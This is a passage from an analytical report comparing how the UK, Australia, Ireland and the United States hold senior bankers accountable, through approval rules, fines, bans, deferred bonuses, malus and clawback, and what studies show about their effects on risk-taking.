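This saves less time than it seems to, since the PRA now typically decides in about four weeks. More importantly, a British or Irish regulator can reject a weak candidate before any harm occurs, while an Australian one usually has to wait for a breach. It is unclear whether approval keeps out many bad managers, because candidates who expect a refusal may withdraw quietly and firms may never nominate people they think will fail.

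Regulators can also make flawed approval decisions. In 2024, the Central Bank of Ireland commissioned Andrea Enria, formerly the top banking supervisor at the European Central Bank, to review its approval process after an appeals tribunal criticised one of its decisions. The UK plans to let firms notify regulators of some senior appointments instead of seeking approval. This would bring it closer to the Australian model, but Australia's experience does not yet show how much risk this creates.

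### Australia's argument over fines

Clifford Chance's *Financial Accountability Regime Bill 2021 (Cth)* (2022) gives A$222 million as the most a court could order a large bank to pay under the BEAR. The court could not fine an executive for breaching a personal duty. In January 2020 the Australian Treasury proposed that the new regime should include such fines, but the bill the government introduced in October 2021 left them out. Zhou (2022), in *Bills Digest No. 18, 2022–23*, notes that the Australian Financial Review attributed the change to industry lobbying.

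The bill lapsed before an election, and the next government introduced an almost identical one. To win the support of the Greens in the Senate, it agreed to add penalties of up to A$1.1 million for individuals. Bank and pension fund executives were furious that nobody had consulted them, and the government backed down, according to Insurance News' *FAR bill hits snag over civil penalties measures*. Parliament passed the law in 2023 without those penalties.

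The Australian Banking Association argued that a ban and the loss of a bonus were already serious punishments, and that no evidence showed they were ineffective. Another opponent of the Greens' amendments, quoted in MinterEllison's *FAR status update*, said that losing deferred pay was in effect a fine, and that adding another could make it harder to recruit good executives. Consumer groups replied that the law would not hold executives to account without penalties. One of them, CHOICE, put the BEAR's financial impact at "precisely zero", pointing out that after three years no bank had paid a fine, no executive had been banned and no bonus had been clawed back.

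CHOICE's figures weaken the banks' argument, because the threat of losing a bonus deters nobody if employers never carry it out. Employers also decide whether to impose this punishment, and they may not want to admit that one of their executives failed. But the figures do not show that fines would have worked better. UK regulators can fine managers but rarely do, so APRA might not have used this power either.

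The final Act does let a court fine a person who helped a firm break its obligations. Mallesons' *How FAR we have come* points this out, as does the responsible minister, quoted in InvestorDaily's *FAR passes Parliament, imposing new accountability on directors*. A person is normally liable for helping only if they knew about the breach, so this power is unlikely to cover a manager who was merely careless.

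In practice, firms have paid the penalties. In November 2026 the Federal Court ordered Bendigo Bank to pay A$8 million in a case that APRA brought under the BEAR. *Bendigo Bank hit with $8m penalty over Alliance Bank cyber breach* (Martin, 2026) reports that a hacker had accessed 257 customer accounts at Alliance Bank, and that the case exposed weak authentication, testing and governance. The bank's shareholders bear the cost of the penalty, as they did before Australia had an accountability regime.

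An earlier and much larger case produced no sanction under the BEAR. APRA began investigating Westpac, a large bank, in December 2019 over its anti-money-laundering controls. It closed the investigation in March 2021 without finding evidence of breaches, according to Reuters' *Australia's banking regulator ends Westpac money laundering probe*. Westpac had already agreed to pay A$1.3 billion to settle claims by the country's financial crime agency.

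### When a court has to agree

APRA can ban people under the FAR without going to court, and its register suggests that it bans more people when it has this power. Until May 2008 it could also ban people itself under older laws, and the register lists more than 100 bans from those years. Parliament then gave the decision to the Federal Court, and the register lists no new bans until the Xinja cases, which came after the BEAR restored APRA's own power.

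The court requirement probably explains only part of the drop in bans. Dozens of the earlier bans date from a single day in January 2004 and concern small pension funds, and others followed the collapse of the insurer HIH. But the drop is large enough to suggest that having to win in court discouraged APRA from seeking bans.

The Xinja cases took years, even though APRA acted without a court. APRA began investigating in May 2021. The first two bans took effect in March 2025, and the third came 14 months later. All three people had used their rights to a review.

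In Ireland, by contrast, the 2023 Act requires the High Court to confirm any sanction that the Central Bank decides to impose, and an older law requires the same for orders barring someone from senior posts. In March 2026 the High Court refused to confirm an order against a senior person at a fund management company because the Central Bank had not followed fair procedures. It also refused to send the case back for a new decision, according to William Fry's *Central Bank Enforcement*. In July the Central Bank commissioned an independent review of its enforcement work, which is due by the end of January 2027.

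The Central Bank of Ireland investigated that case under its earlier procedures. Its *Central Bank statement on High Court judgment* says the 2023 Act has since improved them. Ireland's best-known recent sanction also concerns old conduct. Philip Smith, who ran the insurer RSA's Irish business from 2009 to 2013, received a 13-year disqualification after an investigation into how the company changed its estimates of what large claims would cost. The new regime has applied to executives only since July 2024, so it is too early to judge its record.

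### The United States without a map

American regulators can act against a banker without a statement of responsibilities. They can also pursue more kinds of people than any other authority in the BIS study. The law covers any "institution-affiliated party", which includes directors, employees, controlling shareholders and anyone else who takes part in running the bank. It also covers outside lawyers and accountants who knowingly or recklessly take part in serious misconduct.

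The regulator must first show that the person broke a law or regulation, engaged in an "unsafe or unsound practice", or breached a duty of loyalty or care to the bank. Unsafe practices include hazardous lending, holding too little capital and supervising the bank's officers badly. Some courts have read the phrase to cover only practices with a fairly direct effect on the bank's financial soundness.

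The regulator can impose a fine on any of these grounds, and the bank cannot buy insurance to pay it. To ban someone from the industry, the regulator must also show that the conduct harmed the bank or its depositors, or benefited the person, and that it involved dishonesty or a "willful or continuing disregard" for the bank's safety. Ordinary carelessness is therefore not enough for a ban. By contrast, APRA banned Xinja's chair for six years without alleging dishonesty.

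The largest penalties followed the scandal at Wells Fargo, where staff under pressure to meet sales targets opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In January 2020 the former chief executive, John Stumpf, accepted a lifetime ban from banking and a $17.5 million fine from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branch network, accepted a ban and a $17 million fine in 2023. Stumpf's fine was more than 100 times the PRA's fine on Abarca.

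Wells Fargo is an exception among published American cases, most of which concern middle managers or the heads of small banks. *When the music stops* suggests that decisions in large banks are too dispersed for regulators to establish who was to blame, the problem that the UK's responsibilities maps were meant to solve. Blame was probably easier to establish at Wells Fargo because the sales targets belonged to one division with a clear head and the misconduct continued for years.

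Ben, the hypothetical head of technology who never rehearsed a move to a new software supplier, would be treated differently in each country. In the UK, his statement of responsibilities would show that this was his job. An American regulator would have to establish this from emails, minutes and interviews. It might then fine him for an unsafe practice, but would find it difficult to ban him unless he had ignored repeated warnings. In Australia, APRA could ban him, but not fine him, for failing to take reasonable steps.

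After Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, President Biden and members of both parties proposed making it easier to ban executives of failed banks and recover their pay. The Irish Times' *Banker accountability is easier to demand than deliver* (2023) doubted that they would succeed. The proposals are some evidence that the existing powers, though broad, were poorly suited to executives whose main fault was bad judgement.

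### Design or determination?

The BIS study found little evidence that accountability regimes had led to more enforcement against individuals. The United States, which has no such regime, had the most public information about these cases. The study suggests that a regulator's ability and willingness to act may matter more than which system it uses.

That conclusion also fits Hong Kong and Singapore, where regulators have removed senior people without a new statutory duty. But the American evidence is weaker than it looks, because the United States has thousands of banks and publishes most of its sanctions. Its public record would be longer even if its regulators were no more determined than others. The study also dates from February 2023, before the FAR and the Irish and Korean regimes took effect. It relied on public documents for the United States but used interviews with officials for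 other countries.

APRA and the PRA said that enforcement was never the main purpose of their regimes. They reported that executives understood their businesses better, asked staff more questions and kept better records. Regulators have an interest in saying that their regimes work, though an academic study of Australian banks, discussed later, also found clearer responsibilities.

The paper recommends combining tools instead of choosing one model. It proposes extending accountability to all directors, publishing more guidance on reasonable steps, adding American-style powers over major shareholders and auditors, and limiting insurance that would cancel out a fine or a lost bonus. Most of these proposals seem sensible, but they would not have helped much in the cases that failed. The Irish order collapsed because the procedure was unfair, and regulators could repeat that mistake under any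 design.

The differences between countries that have visibly affected enforcement so far mostly concern what happens after a regulator decides that someone is at fault. Australia can ban a careless chair but cannot fine one directly. The United States has difficulty banning people for carelessness, although it can impose very large fines. In Ireland, a court must confirm the regulator's decision, so a case can fail at the last step. The effect of the maps is harder to see, because every country that has introduced one has also changed its powers, procedures or regulators. South Korea came closest to using a map to fix the problem that had lost it a case, but it is too early to know whether it would win the next one.

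## Deferred bonuses, malus and clawback

A regulator has to prove a breach before it can punish a manager, but an employer can cancel a bonus on weaker evidence. Since the 2008 crisis, many regulators have therefore told banks to hold back part of senior staff's pay until the results of their decisions are clearer.

Before the crisis, bankers could collect much of their reward early. The top five executives at Bear Stearns received about $1.4 billion from cash bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and the top five at Lehman received about $1 billion, according to Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann's *The Wages of Failure* (2010). The executives lost heavily on the shares they still held when the banks collapsed, but kept the money they had already received.

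### From award to clawback

A bank usually sets a manager's bonus after the end of the year. It pays part immediately, in cash and shares, and defers the rest, which the manager receives in instalments over several years. An instalment "vests" when it becomes the manager's property. The bank can cancel an instalment before it vests (malus) or recover it afterwards (clawback).

The EU made deferral compulsory in 2010, following principles published in 2009 by the Financial Stability Board, an international group of regulators. Banks had to defer at least 40% of a bonus for at least three years (Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner, *Effectiveness and (In)Efficiencies of Compensation Regulation*, 2018). The UK added clawback in the PRA's *Clawback* (2014). Australia's accountability regime requires firms to defer at least 40% of an executive's bonus for four years and to cut it if the executive breaches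 a duty under the regime.

The current UK rules, from the PRA (2025), cover "material risk takers", meaning senior managers and other staff who could expose the bank to serious losses. The smallest banks are exempt from malus and clawback. At other banks, the rules give three grounds for malus:

- There is reasonable evidence that the person misbehaved or made a material error.
- The bank or the person's business unit suffers a material downturn in its results.
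- The bank or the unit suffers a material failure of risk management.

The rules require clawback only on the first and third grounds. If a bank lends carefully and a recession still causes heavy losses, it should cut bonuses it has not yet paid, but it does not have to reclaim those it has already paid. A bank can adopt a stricter policy.

None of these grounds requires a breach of regulation, so malus can apply to managers who cannot be held liable under the duty of responsibility. The PRA's *Remuneration* (2025) tells banks to consider cutting the pay of anyone who could reasonably have been expected to know about a failure and did not act, and of senior staff who were only indirectly responsible.

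### A £1 million bonus under UK rules

Suppose a large UK bank awards a senior manager a bonus of £1 million. The bank must defer 40% of the first £660,000, which is £264,000, and 60% of the remaining £340,000, which is £204,000. It holds back £468,000 and pays £532,000 straight away. At least half of the whole bonus must be in shares or similar instruments. If the bank defers only shares, it can pay her £500,000 in cash and £32,000 in shares that she must keep for a year. The deferred shares can vest in four yearly instalments of £117,000, starting a year after the award.

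In year three, after two instalments, the bank discovers that she had ignored warnings about faulty credit checks. By then she has received £766,000, leaving aside changes in the share price. The bank should freeze the remaining instalments while it investigates, and it can then cancel all £234,000 of them. To recover any of the money already paid, it has to use clawback.

If the bank discovers the problem in year six, she has already received the whole bonus, so the bank can't cancel any of it. But clawback lasts for at least seven years from the award, so the bank can still demand back up to £1 million. It can extend the period to ten years if an investigation is under way. It could also cut newer bonuses that she has not yet received, even though they are for work in other years.

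The bank must make "all reasonable efforts" to recover an appropriate amount, which may be less than the full bonus. She would have paid about 47% of the money in tax when she received it, so a demand for £1 million would far exceed what she had kept. She would then have to seek a refund from the tax authority.

### What the UK has relaxed

Before October 2025, the same manager would have waited much longer for her money. The bank had to defer 60% of a bonus this large, and a senior manager's deferred pay vested over seven years, with none vesting until the third year. The table shows how much of the £1 million the bank could cancel and how much it would have to reclaim.

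| Problem discovered | Rules | Not yet paid (malus) | Already paid (clawback) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year three | Before October 2025 | £600,000 | £400,000 |
| Year three | Current | £234,000 | £766,000 |
| Year six | Before October 2025 | £240,000 | £760,000 |
| Year six | Current | £0 | £1,000,000 |

The regulators had proposed a five-year deferral period for senior managers but settled on four years after banks asked for less. They defended the shorter period in the PRA's *PS21/25* (2025) with an internal analysis of how long bad decisions take to come to light. It found that 70% of bad outcomes had emerged within four years, but less than half within three.

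That evidence supports the new rules less than it seems to. Because the shares vest gradually, a manager can have three quarters of them after three years, when most of the problems are still hidden. On average, deferred pay now vests after two and a half years, down from five. The PRA replies that banks can freeze payments during an investigation, cut other bonuses and use clawback. Freezing payments helps only if someone has already noticed the problem, and banks find clawback much harder to use than malus.

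The regulators did tighten one part of the rules. Banks must now consider cutting the pay of managers further up the management chain when something goes wrong, and must base senior managers' bonuses partly on the performance of the areas they are responsible for. This fits well with the SMCR, since each senior manager's statement of responsibilities already records those areas.

The UK abolished the EU's bonus cap on 31 October 2023. The cap had limited a banker's bonus to 100% of fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders agreed. The PRA and FCA argued that it had pushed up salaries and allowances, which a bank cannot cancel or reclaim after a failure.

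### American rules on false accounts

American clawback law is mostly about false accounts. Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act applies when a company has to correct its accounts because of misconduct. The chief executive and chief financial officer must repay any bonuses and share awards they received in the 12 months after the company published the false figures. They must also hand over any profit from selling the company's shares in that time. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that the misconduct does not have to be their own.

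Only the SEC can enforce section 304, so shareholders cannot use it themselves if the SEC decides not to act. The SEC first settled with an individual under the section in 2007, five years after the Act passed, when William McGuire, the former head of the insurer UnitedHealth, agreed to a $468 million settlement over backdated share options.

In October 2022 the SEC adopted a broader rule, which the stock exchanges apply to listed companies. Each company must have a policy for recovering executives' pay if it corrects its accounts, even when the error was an honest mistake. If an executive received a $2 million bonus based on profits but would have earned $1.4 million on the corrected profits, the company must recover the extra $600,000. The policy covers the three years before the correction became necessary, and the company cannot insure her against the loss. It does not cover salary, or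 shares that vest only because she stayed in the job.

| Rule | Trigger | Does the executive have to be at fault? | What the executive can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK malus | Misbehaviour, material error, poor results or a risk failure | No | Bonuses not yet paid |
| UK clawback | Misbehaviour, material error or a risk failure | No, but the bank must weigh how close the person was to a risk failure | Bonuses from at least the past seven years |
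| Section 304 | Corrected accounts, because of misconduct | No, another person's misconduct is enough | 12 months of bonuses, share awards and profits on shares |
| US exchange rule | Corrected accounts, for any reason | No | The excess part of three years' bonuses |

Neither American rule would have helped at Silicon Valley Bank. The bank had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, and its accounts disclosed the losses. It failed because of the risk it had taken, not because of misreporting. Its chief executive, Greg Becker, had sold $3.6 million of shares less than two weeks before the failure.

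In Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress ordered six agencies to prohibit bonuses that encourage inappropriate risk-taking at financial institutions (Troutman Pepper, 2024). The section applies to institutions with at least $1 billion of assets. The agencies proposed a rule in 2011, received more than 10,000 comments and proposed a new version in 2016, according to *The Third Attempt at Section 956* (bankregblog). Under the 2016 version, senior executives at the largest institutions would have waited four years for 60% of their annual bonuses and could have lost that money after a serious failure of risk management.

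Some of the agencies proposed the same text again in May 2024, but the Federal Reserve and the SEC did not join them. The FDIC (2025), which insures bank deposits, explained that the proposal never reached the official register because all six agencies had to agree. The FDIC gave up on publishing it in March 2025. By that September the SEC had moved the rule to its long-term agenda, according to *The Advisors' Blog* (2025), and the United States still has no such rule sixteen years after the Act.

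After the bank failures of 2023, US senators proposed clawbacks that would not have depended on false accounts. In March 2023 senators from both parties proposed that the FDIC should reclaim up to five years of pay from the executives of a failed bank. That June the Senate Banking Committee voted 21 to 2 for a milder bill, which covered bonuses and share profits from the previous two years. The full Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended. The FDIC can already recover two years of pay from executives who were substantially responsible for a failure, but only when the government uses a special procedure for winding up giant financial companies, which it did not use in 2023.

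### Why paying later can help

Deferring a bonus gives the employer time to learn whether a decision was good, but managers value money less when they have to wait for it.

Suppose a head of lending is due a £1 million bonus, which she will lose if a serious failure in her loans emerges before the payment date. The chance of such a failure is 20% if she is careless and 10% if she is careful. She discounts future money at 8% a year. The table shows how much being careful adds to the bonus's value to her. The four-year figure is based on the PRA's analysis, the three-year figure is based on an assumption that 45% of failures have emerged by then, and the last two are guesses.

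| Payment date | Failures discovered by then | Value to her of being careful |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0% | £0 |
| After 3 years | 45% | £36,000 |
| After 4 years | 70% | £51,000 |
| After 7 years | 90% | £53,000 |
| After 10 years | 100% | £46,000 |

If being careful costs her £50,000, perhaps because she has to turn away profitable borrowers, she will still be careful when the bank pays the bonus after four or seven years. She will not be when it pays after three years, because too many failures are still hidden, or after ten, because the money is too distant to matter much.

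A bank's shareholders could choose a sensible delay for paying bonuses without any regulation, but they may choose too short a delay because they do not bear the full cost of a bank failure. The main point of *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) is that when a regulator imposes a longer delay, the bank will respond by changing other parts of the manager's contract.

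If the head of lending has good offers elsewhere, the bank must pay her more to make up for the wait. At her discount rate, £1 million in four years is worth £735,000 today, so the bank might raise the bonus to £1.36 million. She then has more to lose, and being careful is worth £70,000 to her. If she has no better offer, the bank can cut the bonus, because each pound of it now motivates her less. At £900,000, being careful is worth only £46,000 to her, so she stops being careful.

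In the model, a moderate delay reliably improves risk management only when managers have good job offers elsewhere. Otherwise, the effect depends on how quickly information about failures arrives. A very long delay always worsens risk management, because motivating careful work becomes so expensive that the bank settles for less of it. Senior bankers usually have other offers, so the model gives some support to rules like the UK's. But it assumes that the bank withholds the bonus after a failure, which a board may be reluctant to do.

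The old UK rules gave managers a good reason to ask for more money. At an 8% discount rate, waiting for the deferred part of the £1 million bonus cost the manager about £189,000, compared with about £80,000 under the current rules.

Managers can also try to undo the deferral. One who owns deferred shares could bet against her bank's shares, so that she gains if they fall. UK rules forbid this, but a bank may not know what she does with her private money. Changing jobs can also protect a manager's bonus from her old bank. If she resigns, she often loses her deferred bonus, but her new employer may replace it with a "buy-out" award that the old bank cannot cancel. When UK regulators extended clawback to ten years for senior managers, they were looking for ways to let the old bank cut these awards, according to Markets Media's *U.K. Authorities Issue Remuneration Rules*. Their rules now subject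 buy-outs to malus and clawback.

### Does pay change how much risk banks take?

Evidence from before the crisis suggests that early payment was harmful. Kolasinski and Yang, cited in *Deregulating Banker Pay* (De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues, 2026), found that American financial firms whose chief executives could sell their shares and options sooner had more exposure to subprime mortgages and were more likely to fall into financial distress. This does not prove that the pay caused the risk, since a bank that wants to take risks may choose that sort of pay.

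Paying managers in shares is not enough by itself to discourage harmful risk-taking, because a manager who thinks like a shareholder may take risks that are bad for everyone else. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that banks did worse in the crisis when their chief executives' wealth was more closely tied to that of shareholders.

Kleymenova and Tuna carried out the most direct test of compulsory deferral, using the UK's 2010 pay code. They found that UK banks contributed less to risk in the financial system after the code, compared with other UK companies, but not compared with banks in the EU or the United States. The comparison with EU banks is weak evidence either way, because they were adopting similar rules at the time. The comparison with US banks casts more doubt on deferral, though the United States was also tightening its bank regulation.

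A laboratory experiment avoids these problems because the researchers control the pay. In a 2020 Bank of England working paper, Harris, Tanaka and Soane asked volunteers to make investment choices under different bonus schemes. Capping the bonus, or making people liable to lose it after bad results, discouraged risk-taking when the bonus depended only on a person's own performance. The effect weakened when people had to outperform others to earn the bonus. This limitation is serious because banks often compare traders with each other. Volunteers playing for small sums may also behave differently from bankers with a career at stake.

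Colonnello and colleagues studied the EU bonus cap using data on bank executives from 2010 to 2016. They compared executives whose 2013 contracts allowed bonuses of more than 250% of fixed pay, roughly the most the new law permitted, with executives whose contracts already complied. Banks raised fixed pay enough to keep the first group's expected income about the same, and there was no sign that talented executives left in large numbers. But the first group's banks became riskier on several measures, including how much their shares moved with the market. Executives with secure salaries may have made less effort or worried less about losses. Colonnello and colleagues call the results suggestive because the two groups differed from the start.

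De Angelis and colleagues studied the UK's removal of the bonus cap by comparing UK banks with EU banks, which are still subject to it. They looked at changes after the government announced the plan in September 2022 and after the regulators confirmed it in October 2023. Total pay for top managers at UK banks rose by about 19% relative to EU banks. Bonuses rose by 32% and fixed pay fell by 15%. The change was largest at banks that had relied heavily on bonuses in 2013, before the cap.

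The study found little evidence that UK banks became more likely to suffer extreme losses, but their shares became 15% to 22% more sensitive to movements in the whole market, and they borrowed more relative to their capital. Shareholders did not benefit, perhaps because banks had to pay staff more to compete for them.

The two studies are hard to reconcile because banks' sensitivity to the market rose both when the EU introduced the cap and when the UK removed it. The cap probably did not cause both increases. The first study covers the years after the eurozone debt crisis, and the second includes a UK budget announcement that caused market turmoil. The second study has the better comparison, since the cap had affected pay in the UK much more than elsewhere, but it has only two years of pay data after the change, and severe risks can take longer than that to appear.

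The evidence on pay is much more consistent. The cap raised fixed pay, and removing it shifted money back into bonuses. At HSBC, fixed pay for material risk takers in the investment bank fell by 7.5% between 2023 and 2025, while their bonuses rose by 6% (Butcher, 2026, *HSBC's bigger bonuses*). The regulators were therefore right that abolishing the cap would make more pay subject to malus and clawback. Whether that makes bankers more careful depends on whether banks use these powers.

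### How often banks take money back

The best-known case followed the scandal over unauthorised accounts at Wells Fargo. On 20 September 2016 senators publicly questioned John Stumpf, then chief executive. A week later the board cancelled $41 million of his unvested shares and $19 million belonging to Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches. In April 2017, after an internal investigation, the board cancelled another $47 million of Tolstedt's share options and reclaimed $28 million that Stumpf had already received. Including cuts to other executives' pay, the total exceeded $180 million.

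Stumpf lost $69 million in this way, about four times the fine he accepted from his regulator roughly three years later. Withholding or recovering pay can be a powerful sanction when a board decides to use it. But the board had let Tolstedt announce her retirement that July with her awards intact, and it acted only after the scandal became a national controversy.

Stumpf and Tolstedt had already received only about a fifth of the $135 million they lost. Goldman Sachs bankers helped the Malaysian state fund 1MDB raise $6.5 billion, much of which was stolen. The bank later cancelled or reclaimed $174 million in pay, including about $67 million in unpaid bonuses belonging to its top managers at the time, according to Bilanz's *Nun will der Bund den Bankern an die Boni* (2026). The $174 million was a large sum for the people involved but only 6% of the $2.9 billion that Goldman paid to settle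 the case in 2020. In Britain, Barclays also used malus when it withheld Jes Staley's deferred shares.

Banks prefer malus to clawback because they only have to withhold a bonus they haven't yet paid. To claw back a bonus, they may have to sue a former employee who has spent the money, paid tax on it and hired good lawyers. Employment law can also protect pay that someone has already earned. The legal costs may exceed what the bank recovers, and a trial could reveal what the board knew. Directors may also worry that reclaiming bonuses will make it harder to hire people.

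After the collapse of Credit Suisse in 2023, the Swiss government wants to give boards less discretion over whether to act. It plans to let the financial regulator, Finma, force banks to cancel bonuses and even reclaim them, though Bilanz expects true clawback to remain difficult. In the UK, by contrast, a 2026 FCA proposal would let some investment firms choose whether to defer bonuses and would no longer require them to apply malus and clawback, according to DWF's *FCA remuneration re-set*.

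## Does personal accountability change what senior managers decide?

Accountability regimes are supposed to change how carefully managers think, which is much harder to observe than the effects of bonus rules on banks' accounts. Most researchers have asked managers whether they behave differently. Better evidence would come from comparing banks whose leaders became more accountable with similar banks whose leaders did not, as some of the studies of nineteenth-century liability did. The best modern comparison of this kind concerns German savings banks.

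### A new liability law in Lower Saxony

German banks usually have a managing board, which runs the bank, and a supervisory board of outsiders, which monitors the managers. In 2004 the state of Lower Saxony tightened the duties and legal liability of supervisory board members at its savings banks, which are public bodies linked to local authorities. Most lawyers thought that, until then, these board members had the same protection from claims as civil servants. Because the law changed in only one state, *Board Accountability and Risk Taking in Banking* (Körner, 2012) could compare savings banks there with those elsewhere in Germany, before and after the reform.

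That comparison would be misleading if something else happened in Lower Saxony at the same time, such as a local boom. Körner therefore also looked at cooperative banks, which the new law did not cover. Suppose, using invented figures, that capital rose by 0.6% of assets at savings banks in Lower Saxony and by 0.3% at savings banks elsewhere, a difference of 0.3%. If capital at Lower Saxony's cooperative banks also rose by 0.1% of assets more than at cooperative banks elsewhere, conditions in the state probably account for that 0.1%, and the law for the remaining 0.2%.

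The savings banks under the new law increased their capital, which absorbs losses, relative to their assets, and the proportion of their assets that they could quickly turn into cash. Körner concluded that the reform had made them less vulnerable to unexpected losses and sudden cash shortages.

The loss of public guarantees cannot easily explain why savings banks in Lower Saxony behaved differently, because savings banks in other German states lost theirs too. The guarantees had made it impossible for the banks to default, and they ended in July 2005. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* found that the affected banks stopped lending to their riskiest borrowers. Their average loan shrank by 17.5%, and the remaining borrowers paid 0.88 percentage points more in interest. The regional banks that work with the savings banks also suffered bigger cuts to their credit ratings in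 some states than in others, and Körner took this into account.

The design is good, but it relies on a single state, so anything else that affected only Lower Saxony's savings banks in those years could have produced the same result. The findings are also stronger evidence about safety margins than about the quality of lending, because a board can raise both ratios by retaining more profit and holding more cash, even if the bank's loans are as risky as before. Senior managers under the SMCR mostly have to supervise people and systems, and supervision is harder to improve with one decision.

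Körner searched German news reports for cases in which someone had used the new liability rules in Lower Saxony and found none. If the law made the banks safer, it did so through the threat of liability alone. This gives some support to the FCA's argument that a regime can work with little enforcement. Körner also took the rarity of lawsuits against outside directors as a sign that liability rules were already making them careful. This is less convincing, because lawsuits would also be rare if nobody bothered to sue careless directors.

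### Why the SMCR is harder to test

No published study appears to have compared banks under the SMCR with similar firms outside it. The regime began for all British banks on the same day, so there were no exempt banks for comparison. Banks in other countries are a poor substitute, because Britain voted to leave the EU less than four months after the regime began. Insurers joined the full regime later, but their senior managers had been under a similar one since 2016.

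Mortgage lenders might offer a better test. Banks came under the SMCR in March 2016, but lenders that did not take deposits sold similar mortgages and stayed outside the regime until December 2019. Researchers could compare how many customers of each type of lender fell behind on payments or complained. The two types serve somewhat different borrowers, but a study could partly adjust for this.

The effect of Australia's Banking Executive Accountability Regime (BEAR) is hard to test, even though the regime covered large banks a year before smaller ones, which allows a comparison between them. The royal commission on financial misconduct was also at work during that year. If the large banks became more careful, their executives may have been more worried about the commission than about the new law.

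### What Australian bankers reported

The most detailed research on a modern regime is Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh's *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* (2023), which combined a survey with 41 interviews at 15 organisations covered by the BEAR. It mainly examined "felt accountability", which Hall, Frink and Buckley's *An accountability account* (2015) describes as a person's own perception of being accountable. People who feel accountable expect that others whose opinion matters will judge their decisions, and that rewards or penalties will follow.

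The study's theory is that people often decide quickly and intuitively, which leaves them open to overconfidence and groupthink. Someone who expects to justify a decision should look for more information and consider objections. Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh found that the BEAR made senior executives feel more accountable, and that they managed risk more diligently as a result.

*Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* (Canestrari-Soh, 2021) reports that the interviewees noticed executives consulting risk and compliance staff more often and leaving fewer problems unresolved. Committees were less prone to groupthink because members knew that one of them would have to answer for the result. Banks that had embraced the regime saw larger improvements. One interviewee described workshops, lasting several hours, in which executives worked through five or six case studies to find where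 their responsibilities overlapped.

The clearest example of a changed decision came after the scandal over Westpac's money-laundering controls in late 2019, when other banks reviewed their own controls and approved spending they might have refused before the BEAR. Westpac's huge settlement would have frightened them even without the BEAR. But an executive with written responsibility for those controls could plausibly have found it easier to get the money, or been more afraid not to ask for it.

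Executives may feel more accountable and hold more meetings about risk without making better decisions. The study did not test whether the banks had fewer bad loans or broke fewer rules, and it did not compare them with banks outside the BEAR. Xinja's directors were already under the regime in 2020, when the bank misreported its capital. The case shows that registering people under an accountability regime does not guarantee that they will behave responsibly, though one bank is not enough to show that the BEAR failed.

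The 41 interviewees worked in risk, compliance and assurance, and only 18 were registered as accountable persons, according to slides by Sheedy. They were well placed to see whether executives had become more careful, but they also had a reason to like the BEAR, because it gave their departments more influence. The head of a lending division might have described the same changes less favourably.

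Sheedy reports that, in early results from the survey, registered executives and directors felt the most accountable. This is consistent with the BEAR having an effect, but registered people also hold more senior jobs, and a bank's chief executive would probably feel more accountable than an adviser in the compliance team even without the regime.

In *Before the horse has bolted*, Sheedy (2021) expects junior staff to copy executives' habits until those habits become part of the firm's culture. That may happen over time, but the British evidence for it is weak. Canestrari-Soh warned that the BEAR's effect could fade as people forgot the scandals of the time.

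### What British managers said

*SMCR evolution and reform* (2019), by the banks' own trade body, UK Finance, was the first major appraisal of the SMCR. It drew on the views of almost 60 senior managers at more than 25 banking institutions, collected over more than a year. In the results, summarised by the law firm Rahman Ravelli, UK Finance reported a "meaningful and tangible change in culture, behaviour and attitudes towards risk" and said that banks had become more cautious. It found less evidence of the same change below senior management.

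The PRA ran a larger survey for its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), sending questions to 140 banks and insurers, of which 120 replied. Among senior managers, 94% said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry, as did 96% of the departments that administered it. Fewer senior managers (83%) saw an improvement in their own working practices and those of their immediate colleagues, and 14% saw no change.

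In the PRA's survey, firms were describing the PRA's own regime to the PRA, which also approves their senior appointments. In each firm, the first part of the survey went to the senior manager responsible for implementing the SMCR, who could have seemed to be admitting their own failure if they judged the regime poorly. This possible bias matters more than the sample size, which Reid criticised in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* as less than 10% of the roughly 1,500 institutions the PRA regulates. A well-chosen sample of 120 can be quite accurate, and most of the firms the PRA contacted answered.

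People can also overstate a rule's effect without meaning to. A manager who has spent months rewriting job descriptions will want to believe that the work achieved something. She may notice that her bank is more careful than it was in 2008 and credit the SMCR, although the bank also had to hold more capital and defer more of its bonuses. Firms, by contrast, may exaggerate the regime's costs, since complaints might persuade the government to relax the rules. Anyone who left banking because of the regime would not have received the survey.

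The PRA acknowledged that a regulator should treat its own survey with caution. Executives were less enthusiastic when Duff & Phelps, a private consultancy, polled nearly 200 of them around the regime's first anniversary. In that poll, 55% said the SMCR had been good for the industry and 15% said it had been bad, according to FF News' *Increased Personal Liability has been good for the UK Financial Services*. Duff & Phelps asked a different question three years before the PRA's survey, so the gap between its 55% and the PRA's 94% does not measure how much people flattered the regulator.

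The most useful figures in the PRA's report come from bank employees, who have less reason than their bosses to give a flattering answer. In its annual survey, the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asked employees whether senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This suggests a modest improvement, although the mix of people taking part changed over those years.

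Firms' disciplinary records are harder to reconcile with the PRA's survey, in which 94% of firms said the SMCR had made it easier, at least occasionally, to hold individuals to account. Senior managers held about 7,850 roles, but in about four and a half years firms notified the PRA only 16 times that they had disciplined a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules. The PRA called this number "modest". Perhaps senior managers rarely broke the rules, or firms let them leave quietly.

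The evidence from pay records is similar. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious risk events after which they cut the bonus of someone responsible. This shows banks were willing to cut pay, but the PRA found no evidence that the SMCR had made the cuts larger or more frequent.

Researchers from outside both the industry and the regulators got more mixed answers in interviews. Several senior insiders interviewed for Hickman and Brener (2024), in *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, said the SMCR had made decision-making more conscientious and record-keeping clearer. They disagreed about whether the lack of enforcement meant the regime had failed. Some also described managers who avoided risks or turned to lawyers to protect themselves.

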